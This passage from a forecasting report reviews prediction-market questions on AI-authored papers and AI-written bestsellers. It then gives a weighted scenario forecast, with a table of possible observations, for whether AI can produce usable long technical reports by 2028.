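Forecasting sites have a few questions about papers and books, though none of those below is about whether a professional would use a long technical report. In June 2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* was a 63% chance that NeurIPS or one of two similar conferences would publish such a paper before 2028. The forecast had been 80% in September 2025, according to the list of related questions on a Metaculus page by Tamay (2019).

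Models improved considerably during those nine months, so the fall probably has little to do with their writing. The question requires an AI to be named as an author, which conferences can refuse whatever the quality of the paper. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025* (2025) had the same requirement and resolved as "No". Neither question counts a paper written entirely by a model unless the model is named as an author.

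Forecasts of when a top journal will first publish an AI-written paper have moved earlier. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) covers the 50 top-ranked scientific journals, and its median forecast in August 2025 was September 2028. By June 2026, what appears to be the same question had a median of February 2028, as listed on Metaculus' *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post*. The middle half of the 2025 forecasts ran from December 2025 to June 2033, and only about two dozen people had answered, so a few forecasters could have caused the seven-month shift.

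AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* gives a 59% chance that AI-written fiction will reach the New York Times bestseller list. The order of the timeline's entries suggests that the deadline for this forecast is around the start of 2031. The timeline also gives a 55% chance that *Nature* will publish an AI-generated paper by about the end of 2030.

These numbers are of little direct use for the three thresholds, because a good review of water filters doesn't need a bestseller's publicity or the important new results that *Nature* requires.

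### The adjusted forecast

A forecaster can allow for different speeds of progress by estimating the chance of reaching each threshold under several scenarios and taking a weighted average. The last scenario represents the AI Futures view. Its weight of 15% is well below AI Futures' own estimate, because other forecasters expect much slower progress and because governments or developers may intervene.

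| Scenario to the end of 2028 | Weight | Usable report | Average specialist | Leading specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the survey's pace | 10% | 61% | 49% | 7% |
| The survey's pace | 25% | 66% | 55% | 9% |
| 1.4 times the pace | 30% | 70% | 59% | 10% |
| Twice the pace | 20% | 76% | 66% | 13% |
| AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 15% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Weighted average | | 73% | 64% | 21% |

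The estimate for the leading specialist more than doubles, from 9% to 21%, and over half of the new figure comes from the last scenario. Giving that scenario a weight of 5% lowers the estimate to about 14%. The estimates for the other two thresholds barely depend on this dispute, because both thresholds have a good chance of being met at any speed in the table.

The weights still count some evidence twice. METR's report is the main reason to consider a doubled pace, and Lifland and colleagues say it influenced their new forecast most. The margin of error in the trend estimates also covers some uncertainty about the pace. Both overlaps make the averages look better supported than they are.

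Multiplying by the chances of a published test gives 51% for the usable report, 32% for the average specialist and 6% for the leading specialist.

### What should change the estimates

The changes below are in percentage points, starting from 73%, 64% and 21%. They are rough judgments too.

| Observation | Usable report | Average specialist | Leading specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a trial in early 2027, professionals accept at least half of 20 reports unedited | +15 | +10 | +2 |
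| In the same trial, they accept fewer than a quarter | −45 | −25 | −8 |
| Source checkers find material errors in under 5% of long reviews | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Outside evaluators confirm a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | +12 | +16 | +30 |
| None has appeared by the end of 2027 | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| The whole industry pauses frontier training for a year | −8 | −10 | −9 |

The 20-report trial would cost less than $20,000 and could move the first estimate further than any other observation in the table. A bad result would move it three times as far as a good one, because the trend already implies that current models should pass. If someone funded one of the full tests, the chance of a published result would rise towards 100%, but the estimates in the table would stay the same.

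Several of these observations could have a common cause. For example, a year-long pause would also make a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 much less likely, so a forecaster who saw both a pause and no such researcher should subtract only slightly more points than for the pause alone.
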